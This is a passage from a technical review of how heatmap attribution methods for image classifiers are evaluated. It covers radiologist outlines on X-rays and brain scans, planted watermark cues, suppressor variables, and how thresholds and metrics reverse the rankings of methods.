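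The three radiologists took the same test with boxes around their outlines and passed on four to seven of the seven or eight informative findings, so the heatmaps' failures are not just a sign that the task is impossible. But the radiologists' result also depends on which outlines are used as the reference. By IoU, they passed on seven of eight findings when their tighter outlines were scored against the larger ones, and on four of eight when Qiu swapped the two groups.

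The effect of position also appears in a test of models that produce no heatmap. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, divided the Stanford X-rays into 8 by 8 grids and asked general-purpose AI models to name the cell where a given finding was most prominent. The average hit rates over nine findings were:

| | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.9% |
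| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma (a medical model) | 17.7% |
| Chance level | 11.9% |

GPT-4 nevertheless beat the newer GPT-5 on enlarged hearts, by 89.1% to 72.0%. It consistently chose cells near the centre of the image, which works for hearts but not for fluid in the lungs.

### Newer X-ray results and a mammography study

Researchers still use the Stanford outlines. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses them to compare Grad-CAM and similar methods with a network that classifies an X-ray patch by patch. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues reported hit rates of 0.575 for Grad-CAM on a DenseNet and 0.381 on a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. The radiologists' score is higher than the one Gosai and colleagues reported, partly because Chapagai and colleagues count every outlined finding equally, while Gosai and colleagues average over types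 of finding.

Many medical studies don't report how well a person would score on the same test. In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods* (Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, 2024), three breast radiologists drew boxes around cancers on mammograms together, using pathology reports. The reports probably made the boxes more reliable than one reader's judgement. But because the radiologists worked in consensus, we don't know how closely they agreed or how often another radiologist's point would have fallen inside the boxes.

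The classifier found 69% of the cancers in a test set of 748 women, about half of whom had cancer. Grad-CAM's peak fell in or within 15 pixels of a box in 41% of cases, Eigen-CAM's in 35% and Grad-CAM++'s in 30%. Counting only the cancers the classifier detected raised these rates by at most one percentage point, so the cancers it missed don't explain the low rates.

The classifier's design may explain some of the misses. It received two views of the same breast, one from above and one from the side, as two channels of a single image. Grad-CAM computes one heatmap from the last layer, so both views share it, although a tumour can appear in a different place in each. A peak that is right for one view may therefore miss the tumour in the other.

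The scores in Cerekci and colleagues' study show that the heatmaps would be a poor guide to where the cancer is. The researchers conclude that these methods often fail to show how a classifier reached its decision, but the scores don't establish this, because the classifier may have used tissue outside the boxes.

### Training for consistent heatmaps

If a low score can come from either the classifier or the attribution method, a higher score after a change in training is also ambiguous. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (October 2026) studied such a change in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They used 3,064 brain-scan slices from 233 patients, each with a tumour that radiologists had outlined, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell three types of tumour apart. No patient appeared in both the training and test data.

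They trained one version in the ordinary way and another to produce consistent heatmaps as well. If a scan is flipped, for example, its heatmap should flip with it. For each image i in a batch, the extra training term is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i's heatmap after the flip or crop and the heatmap computed from the altered image j, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. If a batch has two images, and the first image's heatmap has a similarity of 0.9 with the heatmap from its own altered image and 0.3 with the heatmap from the other, the loss is about 0.26. The loss falls if the first similarity rises or the second drops. The training did not use the tumour outlines.

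| | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Grad-CAM peak on tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Mass score | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose for every type of tumour. The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion improved, deletion got worse, and the score on a test that removes whole regions in order of their average heatmap value stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the typical variation between the five patient splits.

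These tests are harder to interpret because they compare two different classifiers. The areas under the insertion and deletion curves both rose by 0.05. A classifier that keeps a high class score for longer on damaged images would raise both areas, whatever its heatmaps looked like.

The extra training term could also move heatmaps onto tumours without making the classifier rely more on the tumours, because it rewards heatmaps that differ between images, and tumours are among the things that differ most between scans. Akter and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they used one network design, one attribution method and one random seed. They conclude only that better localisation should not count as evidence of better faithfulness.

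### Recognising a tumour from the rest of the slice

Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the type of tumour in this collection of brain scans can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including anatomy and the way the slices were selected. A heatmap might therefore miss the tumour and still be faithful to the model.

Each image is a single slice that someone picked from a full scan to show the tumour. Pituitary tumours grow in or near the pituitary gland at the base of the brain, so a slice that shows one also shows the structures around the gland. A classifier could learn to recognise these structures and label the image "pituitary tumour" without using the tumour itself. *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery* reports that the collection mixes slices from three viewing planes. If one plane is more common for one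 type of tumour, a classifier could also use the plane as a clue.

Pituitary tumours have by far the lowest localisation scores. With ordinary training, the classifier recognised 94.9% of them, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on the tumour in only 7.1% of the slices, compared with 25.0% for gliomas and roughly 58% for meningiomas (inferred from the overall rate). A faithful heatmap could score this low if the classifier used the surrounding anatomy. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could also explain the low score.

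The deletion score for pituitary tumours seems to favour the first explanation. It is the best of the three tumour types, at 0.07, because the class score collapsed soon after the highlighted pixels were removed. But the insertion score is the worst, at 0.43. The classifier may stop predicting "pituitary tumour" when almost any part of the slice is missing. Deleting pixels in random order would show whether the heatmap's order matters. Covering the tumours and counting how many the classifier still classifies correctly would be a more direct test.

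If the classifier relies on the surrounding anatomy, moving its heatmaps onto the tumour raises the score but hides this reliance from the doctor.

### Finding the disease and checking the classifier

Scores against expert outlines directly measure how well heatmaps locate lesions for doctors, and they support using heatmaps for this purpose only for some findings. In tests by Chapagai and colleagues, the DenseNet's hit rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the hospital where it was trained, but 5% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. Enlarged hearts are also the easiest finding to hit by position alone.

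The same scores don't support using heatmaps to check the classifier's evidence, and Qiu shows that the two uses can conflict. Qiu multiplied a class activation map by a second map that marks where an X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels and contains no information about the classifier. The table compares the combined map, called PACE, with two ordinary methods on ChestX-ray14. The first score is the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1, averaged over findings. The second is the rank correlation between the heatmap and the change in the class score from covering small squares of the X-ray.

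| Heatmap | Boxes that overlap the reference | Correlation with effect of covering |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 48.4% | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 53.3% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 59.8% | 0.154 |

PACE had the highest overlap but was the least faithful explanation, as measured by correlation. Its lead in overlap disappears under other rules for drawing the box, but its correlation was also the lowest on two other networks and on the Stanford X-rays. The map of unusual places reached 50.4% on its own, slightly more than the class activation map, but it has no connection with the classifier and so cannot explain it.

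A heatmap might still help doctors notice a classifier's wrong findings. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from three sites, where between 47% and 66% of the findings their classifiers reported were wrong. They divided each heatmap's mass score for the chest by its chance level. If the chest fills 60% of an X-ray and contains 90% of the heatmap's value, the ratio is 1.5. For the DenseNet, the median ratio was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and incorrect findings.

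At the training hospital, a correct report scored higher on the heatmap measure than an incorrect one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The classifier's confidence ranked them correctly 65% of the time. In Hanoi the figures were 62% and 69%. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based error detector tuned at the training hospital made no meaningful difference at two of the sites and made the DenseNet's detector worse in Hanoi. The researchers' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so its heatmap looks as plausible as that of a correct report.

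Chapagai and colleagues' measure is coarse because it counts any highlighting inside the chest as plausible. A heatmap for fluid around the lungs would count as plausible even if it highlighted the heart, an error a radiologist might notice. They did not test radiologists, so their results rule out this automatic check but not a careful check by a person.

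## Watermarks and other planted cues

Doctors and developers want heatmaps to warn them when a classifier relies on something other than the disease. Zhou and colleagues give the example of X-rays that come partly from a general hospital and partly from a cancer centre. If the centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, a classifier can use the timestamp to predict cancer, because the centre's images show cancer far more often. Researchers cannot test heatmaps on such a flaw until someone has discovered it, so they plant a cue of their own, train a model that has to use it, and check whether the heatmaps highlight it.

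The difficult part is making sure that the model uses the cue. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe an early collection, Decoy MNIST, which adds grey patches to the corners of images of handwritten digits. The shade of a patch indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The collection's reference region is the digit, although an ordinary model trained on these images can be expected to use the patches.

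### Labels that only the cue can predict

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and trained networks to tell two similar species apart. Before training, they kept each photograph's label with probability r and switched it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels are random, so they can't be predicted from the bird. They then added a cue to every photograph with the first label and to none with the second. A model that ignores the cue will be right about half the time, so a model that is right 95% of the time must use it. This avoids the problem they had found in Yang and Kim's graded series, where the background alone was enough to recognise the scene.

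The five cues were a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels and a watermark. The reference region covers every pixel that the cue could change, even in photographs without the cue. If only one class has watermarks, for example, an empty corner is evidence for the other class, so a heatmap that highlights it is correct. The score is the share of the heatmap's total absolute value that lies in the reference region.

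Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. Their heatmaps should have had nearly all of their value in the reference region, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. The best was a gradient-based version of SHAP, which, like KernelSHAP, estimates game-theoretic credit. On average, it put 69% of its value in regions that covered 40% of the image, 1.7 times as much as an even spread would. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The methods were often better at highlighting a watermark that was present than the place where one was missing. LIME, for example, hides patches of the image to measure the effect, which can remove a watermark but can hardly create one.

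However, a score near 100% is a strict requirement. High accuracy shows that the bird doesn't decide the label, but the bird may still shift the class score slightly, say from 8 to 9. The gradient outside the reference region is then small but not zero, and many small absolute values can add up to a large share. Part of the missing 31% may therefore accurately reflect weak influences. The results during training are harder to explain this way. As a network's accuracy rose, it must have relied more on the cue, but only SHAP's heatmaps for watermarks showed a consistent increase.

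Zhou and colleagues also made the labels only partly random. With r = 0.8, a model can reach at most 80% accuracy using only the bird and 100% using the cue, while guessing gives 50%. Adding the cue first raises accuracy by 50 points, and adding it after the bird raises it by at least 20, for an average of at least 35. The same calculation gives the bird at most 15, so the cue should get at least 35/50 = 70% of the credit. As r rose, SHAP gave the watermark less credit, as it should. It showed no such trend for the other four cues, although it is meant to approximate this kind of calculation.

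### Models that combine several objects

Images with only one cue are an easy case. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) consider a model that might detect a baseball bat from the bat itself or infer it from a hitter and a glove. The usual pointing game (they use the name for any comparison with an object's region, including IoU) takes the bat as the reference in both cases. The ideal version would take the hitter and the glove as the reference if the model used those.

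Kim and colleagues simulated the ideal version with simple pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. White objects (the letter A or B, a large box and a small box) appear in random places on a black background. They labelled the pictures by one of seven rules and trained a network on each rule. They then tested each network on every combination of objects to confirm that it followed its rule. Accuracy was at least 90% on each combination and usually close to 100%.

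The correct heatmap for a picture depends on the rule. The table shows this for a picture with the large box and the letter B but no small box.

| Rule that the network follows | Objects that the heatmap should highlight |
|---|---|
| Answer 1 if the large box is there, otherwise 0 | large box |
| Answer 0 for A and 1 for B | letter |
| Answer 1 if both boxes are there, otherwise 0 | none |
| With the large box, the small box decides; without it, the letter decides | large box |
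| With the large box, the letter decides; without it, the small box decides | large box and letter |

Kim and colleagues mainly used the mass score, which they calculated separately for relevant and irrelevant objects. They counted a score above 0.5 on the relevant objects as a success. IoU can be perfect even when a heatmap also highlights an irrelevant object. This happens if the relevant object has a value of 1, a smaller, irrelevant one has 0.8, and the cut-off keeps only as many pixels as the relevant object has. In their example of such a heatmap, the mass score is 0.75 for the relevant object and 0.24 for the irrelevant one.

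When the network relied on one object, most methods scored above 0.5 on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to the picture lowered every method's score, although the network did not use them. On the five rules that involve several objects, even the best methods (Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT) only just reached 0.5 on average, and nearly every method failed on some combination of objects. Integrated Gradients highlighted almost everything in the picture under every rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from the heatmaps. Scores fell further when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums.

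The reference for these rules depends on a convention that some methods don't follow. Under the fourth rule in the table, 13 of the 15 methods and variants had their lowest score on pictures like the one described. The reference is the large box alone, because changing the letter has no effect while that box is there. But the letter would decide the answer if the box were gone, and a game-theoretic method includes that effect. The rule doesn't specify the network's output for an empty picture, so suppose it is 0.5. The letter alone gives 1, and the box gives 0 with or without the letter. Averaging over both orders of adding the objects gives the letter +0.25 and the box −0.75. An exact calculation would score 0.75 by absolute value, not 1. All the methods scored below 0.5 on these pictures, so the convention can explain only part of the failure.

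### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In a well-known case from 2019, LRP heatmaps for photographs of horses highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared more often on one class than on another. Many people took this as evidence that LRP can reveal what a model has learnt. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that the watermark might have stood out in the heatmaps even if the model had not relied on it. To test this, they trained classifiers on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs in three versions:

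- Tied: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark.
- Unrelated: half of the dogs and half of the cats have one.
- Absent: no training photograph has one.

The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with text in the upper part of the picture. Clark and colleagues trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data. The table gives the average AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

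| Watermark in training | Tested on tied | Tested on unrelated | Tested on absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Unrelated | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with the tied watermark are the most accurate as long as the tie holds, but they lose 13 points when it is broken, so they clearly used the watermark. The networks trained with the unrelated watermark do equally well on all three test sets, so they learnt to ignore it or cancel its effect.

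Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both. They divided the average absolute value on the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. This ratio equals the mass score divided by its chance level. The watermark fills 12% of the image, so a ratio of 2 means that it receives 24% of the total value. If heatmaps reflect what a network has learnt, the ratio should be much higher for the tied watermark than for the unrelated one. These are the averages for cats:

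| Method | Tied | Unrelated | Absent | Tied, test image without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
| Raw image | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

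The ratio rises whenever the test image has a watermark, whatever the network learnt in training. Across all three kinds of training, the watermark's presence explains 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (measured by R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark was tied or unrelated in training explains at most 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

The last two rows involve no classifier. The edge filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours, and the raw image row uses brightness as the measure of importance. The edge filter's ratio of 1.79 is close to those of Integrated Gradients and LRP for networks trained with the unrelated watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond mainly to visual prominence, which they call salience, and much less to what the network has learnt.

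The networks that never saw a watermark in training make this conclusion less certain. They have the highest ratios, and including them raises the share of variation that training explains to between 8% and 31%. Their heatmaps may be right, because the unfamiliar logo does affect their output. Their AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.87 and 0.85 when watermarks appear in the test images. A faithful heatmap should show this effect, even though these networks have learnt nothing about watermarks.

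### Why bright pixels get high values

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks trained on images with watermarks. For deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the ratio.

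The formula for Integrated Gradients largely explains this reversal. It multiplies the accumulated gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which was zero here. If a network's score rises by 2 for each unit of brightness, a pixel with a brightness of 0.9 contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 when zero stands for black. On the reversed scale, where zero stands for white, the same pixel has the value 0.1 and contributes −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. Both numbers are correct because they compare the pixel with different baselines. With a black baseline, the multiplication gives more weight to bright pixels, including those in a bright watermark. The choice of baseline also made a large difference on CLEVR-XAI.

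A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the tied version, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. In the unrelated version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the tied version had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 on the unrelated version, so they relied heavily on lightness.

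For these networks, a dark picture is as informative as a bright one, so a faithful heatmap should give the lightness values more importance in both than in a normal picture. For every kind of training, four of the five methods instead gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures when lightness was tied to the class, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise.

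Deconvolution is also the only one of the five methods that doesn't multiply by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP do, and LRP divides credit in proportion to each input's activity times its weight. In the watermark experiment, deconvolution's ratios also depended least on whether the test image had a watermark and most on the kind of training. Much of what Clark and colleagues attribute to prominence may therefore come from this multiplication. It can't explain the whole effect, because deconvolution still gave visible watermarks more importance, and LRP-αβ did so even on the reversed colour scale.

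### Features that only cancel noise

The unrelated watermark carries no information about the class, but it brightens the fur underneath, and a good classifier may use the logo's shape to subtract that brightening. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target but improves the prediction by helping to remove noise from another feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a two-variable example. The class z is 1 or −1. The first feature is the class plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. With noise of 2 or −2, there are four cases:

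| Class z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The sign of x₁ gives the right class in only two of the four cases, and x₂ alone is useless for predicting the class. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right. Its gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two features are equally important by absolute value. Wilming and colleagues show that many other methods also assign importance to x₂. A deletion test does too, because removing x₂ lowers the accuracy from 100% to 50%.

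Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a mistake. They argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. In one of their examples, blood pressure depends on both age and a disease, which are unrelated to each other, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees that age is "important" might think that age predicts the disease, or might reject a sound model. A hiring model may likewise use a protected attribute such as sex only to remove its influence from other features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses the same requirement in a method for generating test data in which the important features are known.

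The opposing view is that a heatmap should describe the model. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues stress in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that attribution reflects what a model has learned, which may not match how useful each feature is in the data. The model x₁ − x₂ fails without x₂, and a heatmap that left out x₂ would hide that dependence.

Requiring each feature to be associated with the target also excludes features that matter only in combination. If two coins each give 1 or −1 and the target is their product, neither coin alone reveals anything about the target, but together they determine it. The association rule would count neither as important. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that judging features one at a time is not enough. The problem matters even more for images, because an object can appear anywhere and a single pixel may have almost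 no association with the class.

Martin and Haufe's solution uses knowledge of cause and effect. In their main example, a patient has eaten breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 129 fits both a healthy patient who ate 110 grams and a diabetic one who ate 10. Someone reading ordinary Shapley values could therefore conclude that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Their version calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly, and it gives breakfast no importance. But it needs a diagram of causes and effects, which nobody has for the pixels of a photograph.

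Much of the dispute comes from two ways of changing the input. If x₂ changes alone, the output x₁ − x₂ changes. If the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ change by the same amount, so the output stays the same. A gradient describes the first kind of change. Someone who asks whether a watermark sways the classifier is usually asking about the second kind, that is, whether the prediction would be different if the photograph had no watermark. The answer can be no even though the classifier needs the watermark's pixels to cancel the watermark's effect.

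For the same reason, Clark and colleagues' comparison of tied and unrelated watermarks can't prove that the heatmaps are unfaithful. A network that cancels out the watermark does use those pixels, so high absolute values there may be accurate. The comparison does show that a user can't tell from a highlighted watermark whether the network has learnt to use it as a shortcut or cancels it out.

### How far the result reaches

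All five methods in the study rely on gradients or on passing a signal backwards through the network. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME, and they used only one type of small convolutional network. Grad-CAM doesn't multiply its map by the pixel values, but the map can still follow visible objects. The study does not show how strongly.

The use of absolute values also matters because it hides a feature's net effect. When a network cancels a watermark, some of the values there should be positive and others negative, so their sum should be close to zero. The sum should stay large for a network that treats the watermark as evidence of a dog. Absolute values remove this difference, but they are suitable for finding every pixel that matters. Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from training images, starting with the highest values from Integrated Gradients, and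 retrained the classifier. Pixels with negative values on the object survived the removal and still helped the new classifier to recognise it. When they ranked the pixels by absolute value instead, accuracy fell to six points below what random removal gave.

Despite the low R², the heatmaps did differ with the training. For LRP-αβ, the average ratio on cats was 2.11 with the tied watermark and 1.77 with the unrelated one, and the differences between these two kinds of training were statistically significant for every method. It is unclear how large the difference should have been. In the tied version, the watermark alone would give an AUROC of 0.80, and the animals alone gave about 0.89, so the networks could benefit from using both.

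*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on such differences by comparing explanations of models trained with and without a planted cue, and argues that some methods may be able to detect cues the user doesn't know about. It was partly a response to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), in which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found the methods ineffective when users did not know what to look for, especially with hard-to-see cues such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also falsely flagged cues the model did not use. The two positions are compatible, because researchers who have a model trained without the cue can detect a small difference by comparison, but a hospital with a single classifier usually has no such model.

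Some earlier results also show that explanations don't always highlight a prominent cue. The coloured square that Bang and colleagues added to handwritten digits was equally visible in both versions of their experiment, but the gradient peaked on it only for the network trained on informative colours. This was an easier test than a translucent logo with an 80% association with the class, because the plain gradient isn't multiplied by pixel values and the informative square allowed almost perfect accuracy.

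### Controls for prominence

If a reference object is also the most prominent thing in the picture, a method can score well by highlighting whatever stands out. Clark and colleagues say this may have inflated scores for brain lesions and artificial lesions in medical images. The same may be true of Kim and colleagues' white shapes on black and of many photographs with a single large subject. The problem is smaller when several objects are equally conspicuous, as in CLEVR-XAI, or when two classifiers receive the same picture, as in Yang and Kim's benchmark, where an edge filter gains nothing.

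The easiest control is to score an edge filter and the raw image against the same reference regions. The centre point in the pointing game shows how much of a score comes from position, and these two baselines would show how much comes from edges and brightness. In Clark and colleagues' table, Integrated Gradients scores 1.89, well above an even spread (1) but only slightly above the edge filter (1.79).

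A stronger control is to add a decoy logo to every photograph, with the same size and brightness as the first logo but no tie to the class. A method that follows prominence would give the two logos about equal importance. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with beer reviews. In one half of each review, the choice between "a" and "the" revealed the label, and in the other half it was random. The models were over 97% accurate, but their attention weights, which people often read as importance, sometimes favoured "a" and "the" in the random half.

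Experimenters can also vary how visible a cue is while keeping it equally useful. Zhou and colleagues did this at five levels, for example with watermark text from 7 to 15 pixels high. Only SHAP's values for the watermark rose consistently with visibility. The other combinations of method and cue showed no clear trend, which is evidence against the idea that more visible cues always get more importance. Clark and colleagues compared only images with and without the watermark, so their results can't show whether a fainter one would have received less importance.

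The most direct control is to measure the watermark's effect on the network's output. Clark and colleagues already had each test photograph with and without the watermark. Subtracting the two class scores would show how much the watermark changed the output for that photograph. The heatmaps could then be checked to see whether they gave the watermark more value in photographs where it had a larger effect. The watermark is equally prominent in every pair, so prominence alone would produce little correlation between heatmap value and effect.

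## The same heatmaps scored under different settings

A researcher scoring a heatmap against a reference region has to choose the form of the region, the metric and often a threshold. These choices can change which of two heatmaps scores higher, even when the images and the model stay the same.

Suppose an image is divided into a 10 by 10 grid. The object's outline contains 18 cells, and the tightest box around the object contains 30. Heatmap A has its ten highest values on the object and weaker values around it, many of them inside the box. Heatmap B covers more of the object, but its highest value and two other strong values lie outside the object.

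| Score | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, outline | hit | miss | A |
| Mass score, outline | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| Mass score, box | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| IoU with outline, top 10 cells kept | 0.56 | 0.33 | A |
| IoU with outline, top 30 cells kept | 0.41 | 0.50 | B |

If each heatmap keeps only its top 10 cells, the outline contains all 10 of A's, for an IoU of 10/18, and 7 of B's, for an IoU of 7/21. With the top 30, it contains 14 of A's (14/34) and 16 of B's (16/32). Replacing the outline with the box reverses the heatmaps' order on the mass score, and keeping more cells reverses it on IoU. Dividing the mass scores by their chance levels, 0.18 for the outline and 0.30 for the box, doesn't change which heatmap scores higher for either region, because both heatmaps' scores for a given region are divided by the same number.

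### Reversals on brain scans and skin lesions

Real heatmaps change rank in the same way. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues computed the IoU between heatmaps and tumour outlines on 859 brain scans, keeping only the pixels above 30%, 50% or 70% of each heatmap's maximum. The table gives the IoU in percent and the rank among ten methods, including two versions of their own method.

| Method | Above 30% | Above 50% | Above 70% |
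|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM (their main version) | 16.3 (1st) | 15.4 (1st) | 7.3 (8th) |
| LayerCAM | 8.0 (8th) | 14.7 (3rd) | 15.9 (1st) |

The values in the researchers' heatmaps fall off quickly around the peak, so a high threshold leaves only a small part of the tumour. LayerCAM's heatmaps are broader and need a high threshold to shrink to the tumour's size. LayerCAM therefore scores best under the strictest setting, although its heatmaps barely change when the classifier's final stage is randomised. The main results use the 50% threshold, which favours the researchers' method because they chose its settings, on separate scans, using IoU at that threshold and two other scores.

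On everyday photographs, their method came first in the pointing game but eighth on IoU with boxes. They blame the metric, because the boxes fill 44% of the picture on average and a heatmap that spreads widely scores better against a large box. For objects that cover less than a tenth of the picture, their method had the highest IoU at the 30% and 50% thresholds. At 70% it came eighth on these small objects too, so large boxes can't be the whole explanation.

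*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions. LIME ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, because the other methods' scores fell as the threshold rose. LIME's IoU stayed at 0.157 because its heatmaps behaved as if they had only two values.

Aksoy reports that the threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points, but that figure describes a change in scores. It comes from plain Integrated Gradients, whose IoU dropped from 0.090 to 0.020 but which ranked last at all three thresholds.

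Aksoy proposes scoring heatmaps by the area under the curve of IoU for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, instead of at a single threshold. This still favours heatmaps that give the whole object high values. Suppose a heatmap marks exactly the right pixels, half of them with the value 1 and half with 0.4. Its IoU is 1 up to a threshold of 0.4 and 0.5 after that, so the area is 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.625. A heatmap that gives every one of these pixels a 1 gets 0.90, the maximum. If the pixels marked 0.4 do matter less to the model, the first heatmap is more faithful but scores lower.

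Researchers who train models to locate objects from image labels alone ran into the threshold problem years earlier. According to *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), some newer methods produce more spread-out heatmaps than class activation maps do. At a fixed threshold, the wider spread can look like an improvement even if the boxes are no better when each method uses its best threshold. An earlier version, *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), therefore recommends finding the best threshold for each method and dataset. This suits comparisons of how well methods locate objects, but the tuning requires annotated images.

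### One mask, four reference regions

In November 2026, Karagoz and colleagues varied the settings systematically. They treat every score as the result of five choices:

- the attribution method
- the form of the reference region
- the metric
- whether the metric uses the heatmap's continuous values or only a set of kept pixels
- the threshold that selects this set, if there is one

The researchers used four datasets: flat pictures of circles, squares and triangles; three-dimensional images of spheres, cubes and pyramids; brain scans with outlined tumours; and CT scans of lungs. They trained a convolutional network on each. After looking at 15 attribution methods, they chose four that produce differently shaped heatmaps: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient.

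Each object's mask provided four reference regions. The first was the mask itself. The second was the boundary, the difference between a slightly expanded and a slightly shrunken copy of the mask. The third was a box, the tightest rectangle around each connected part. The fourth was a point, a disk with a radius of two pixels centred on the spot farthest from the object's edge. In three dimensions, the point was a marker of seven cells at the object's centre.

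These regions differ greatly in size. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the mask of a circle 60 pixels wide covers about 2,830 pixels and its box covers 3,600. The boundary, taken as the band between the mask grown by one pixel and the mask shrunk by one pixel, covers about 380, and the point covers 13. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would have a mass score of 0.056 for the mask but only 0.0003 for the point, so raw scores for different forms of reference are not comparable.

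### Continuous and thresholded scores

Karagoz and colleagues used five metrics, each in two forms. "Kept pixels" are those that pass the threshold.

| Metric | Thresholded form | Continuous form |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | overlap of the kept pixels with the region | sum of the smaller of the heatmap's and region's values at each pixel, divided by the sum of the larger |
| Pointing game | whether the highest pixel lies in the region | mass score after raising every value to a power α |
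| Mass score | share of the kept pixels inside the region | share of the total value inside the region |
| Leakage | share of the kept pixels outside the region | share of the total value outside the region |
| Hausdorff distance | largest distance from a pixel in either set to the nearest pixel in the other | average over the region's pixels of their distances to all heatmap pixels, weighted by value and added up |

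Leakage is always 1 minus the mass score, so they left it out of the rankings.

The score in the continuous pointing game also depends on the power α. Suppose a heatmap has two pixels with the value 0.8 on the object and one with the value 1.0 off it. With α = 1, the score is the ordinary mass score, 1.6/2.6 = 0.62. With α = 10, it falls to 0.18, and as α grows further it approaches 0, the result of the ordinary pointing game. The continuous distance depends on the heatmap's total value. Halving all the values halves the distance, so a fainter heatmap gets a better score unless all heatmaps are first scaled to the same total.

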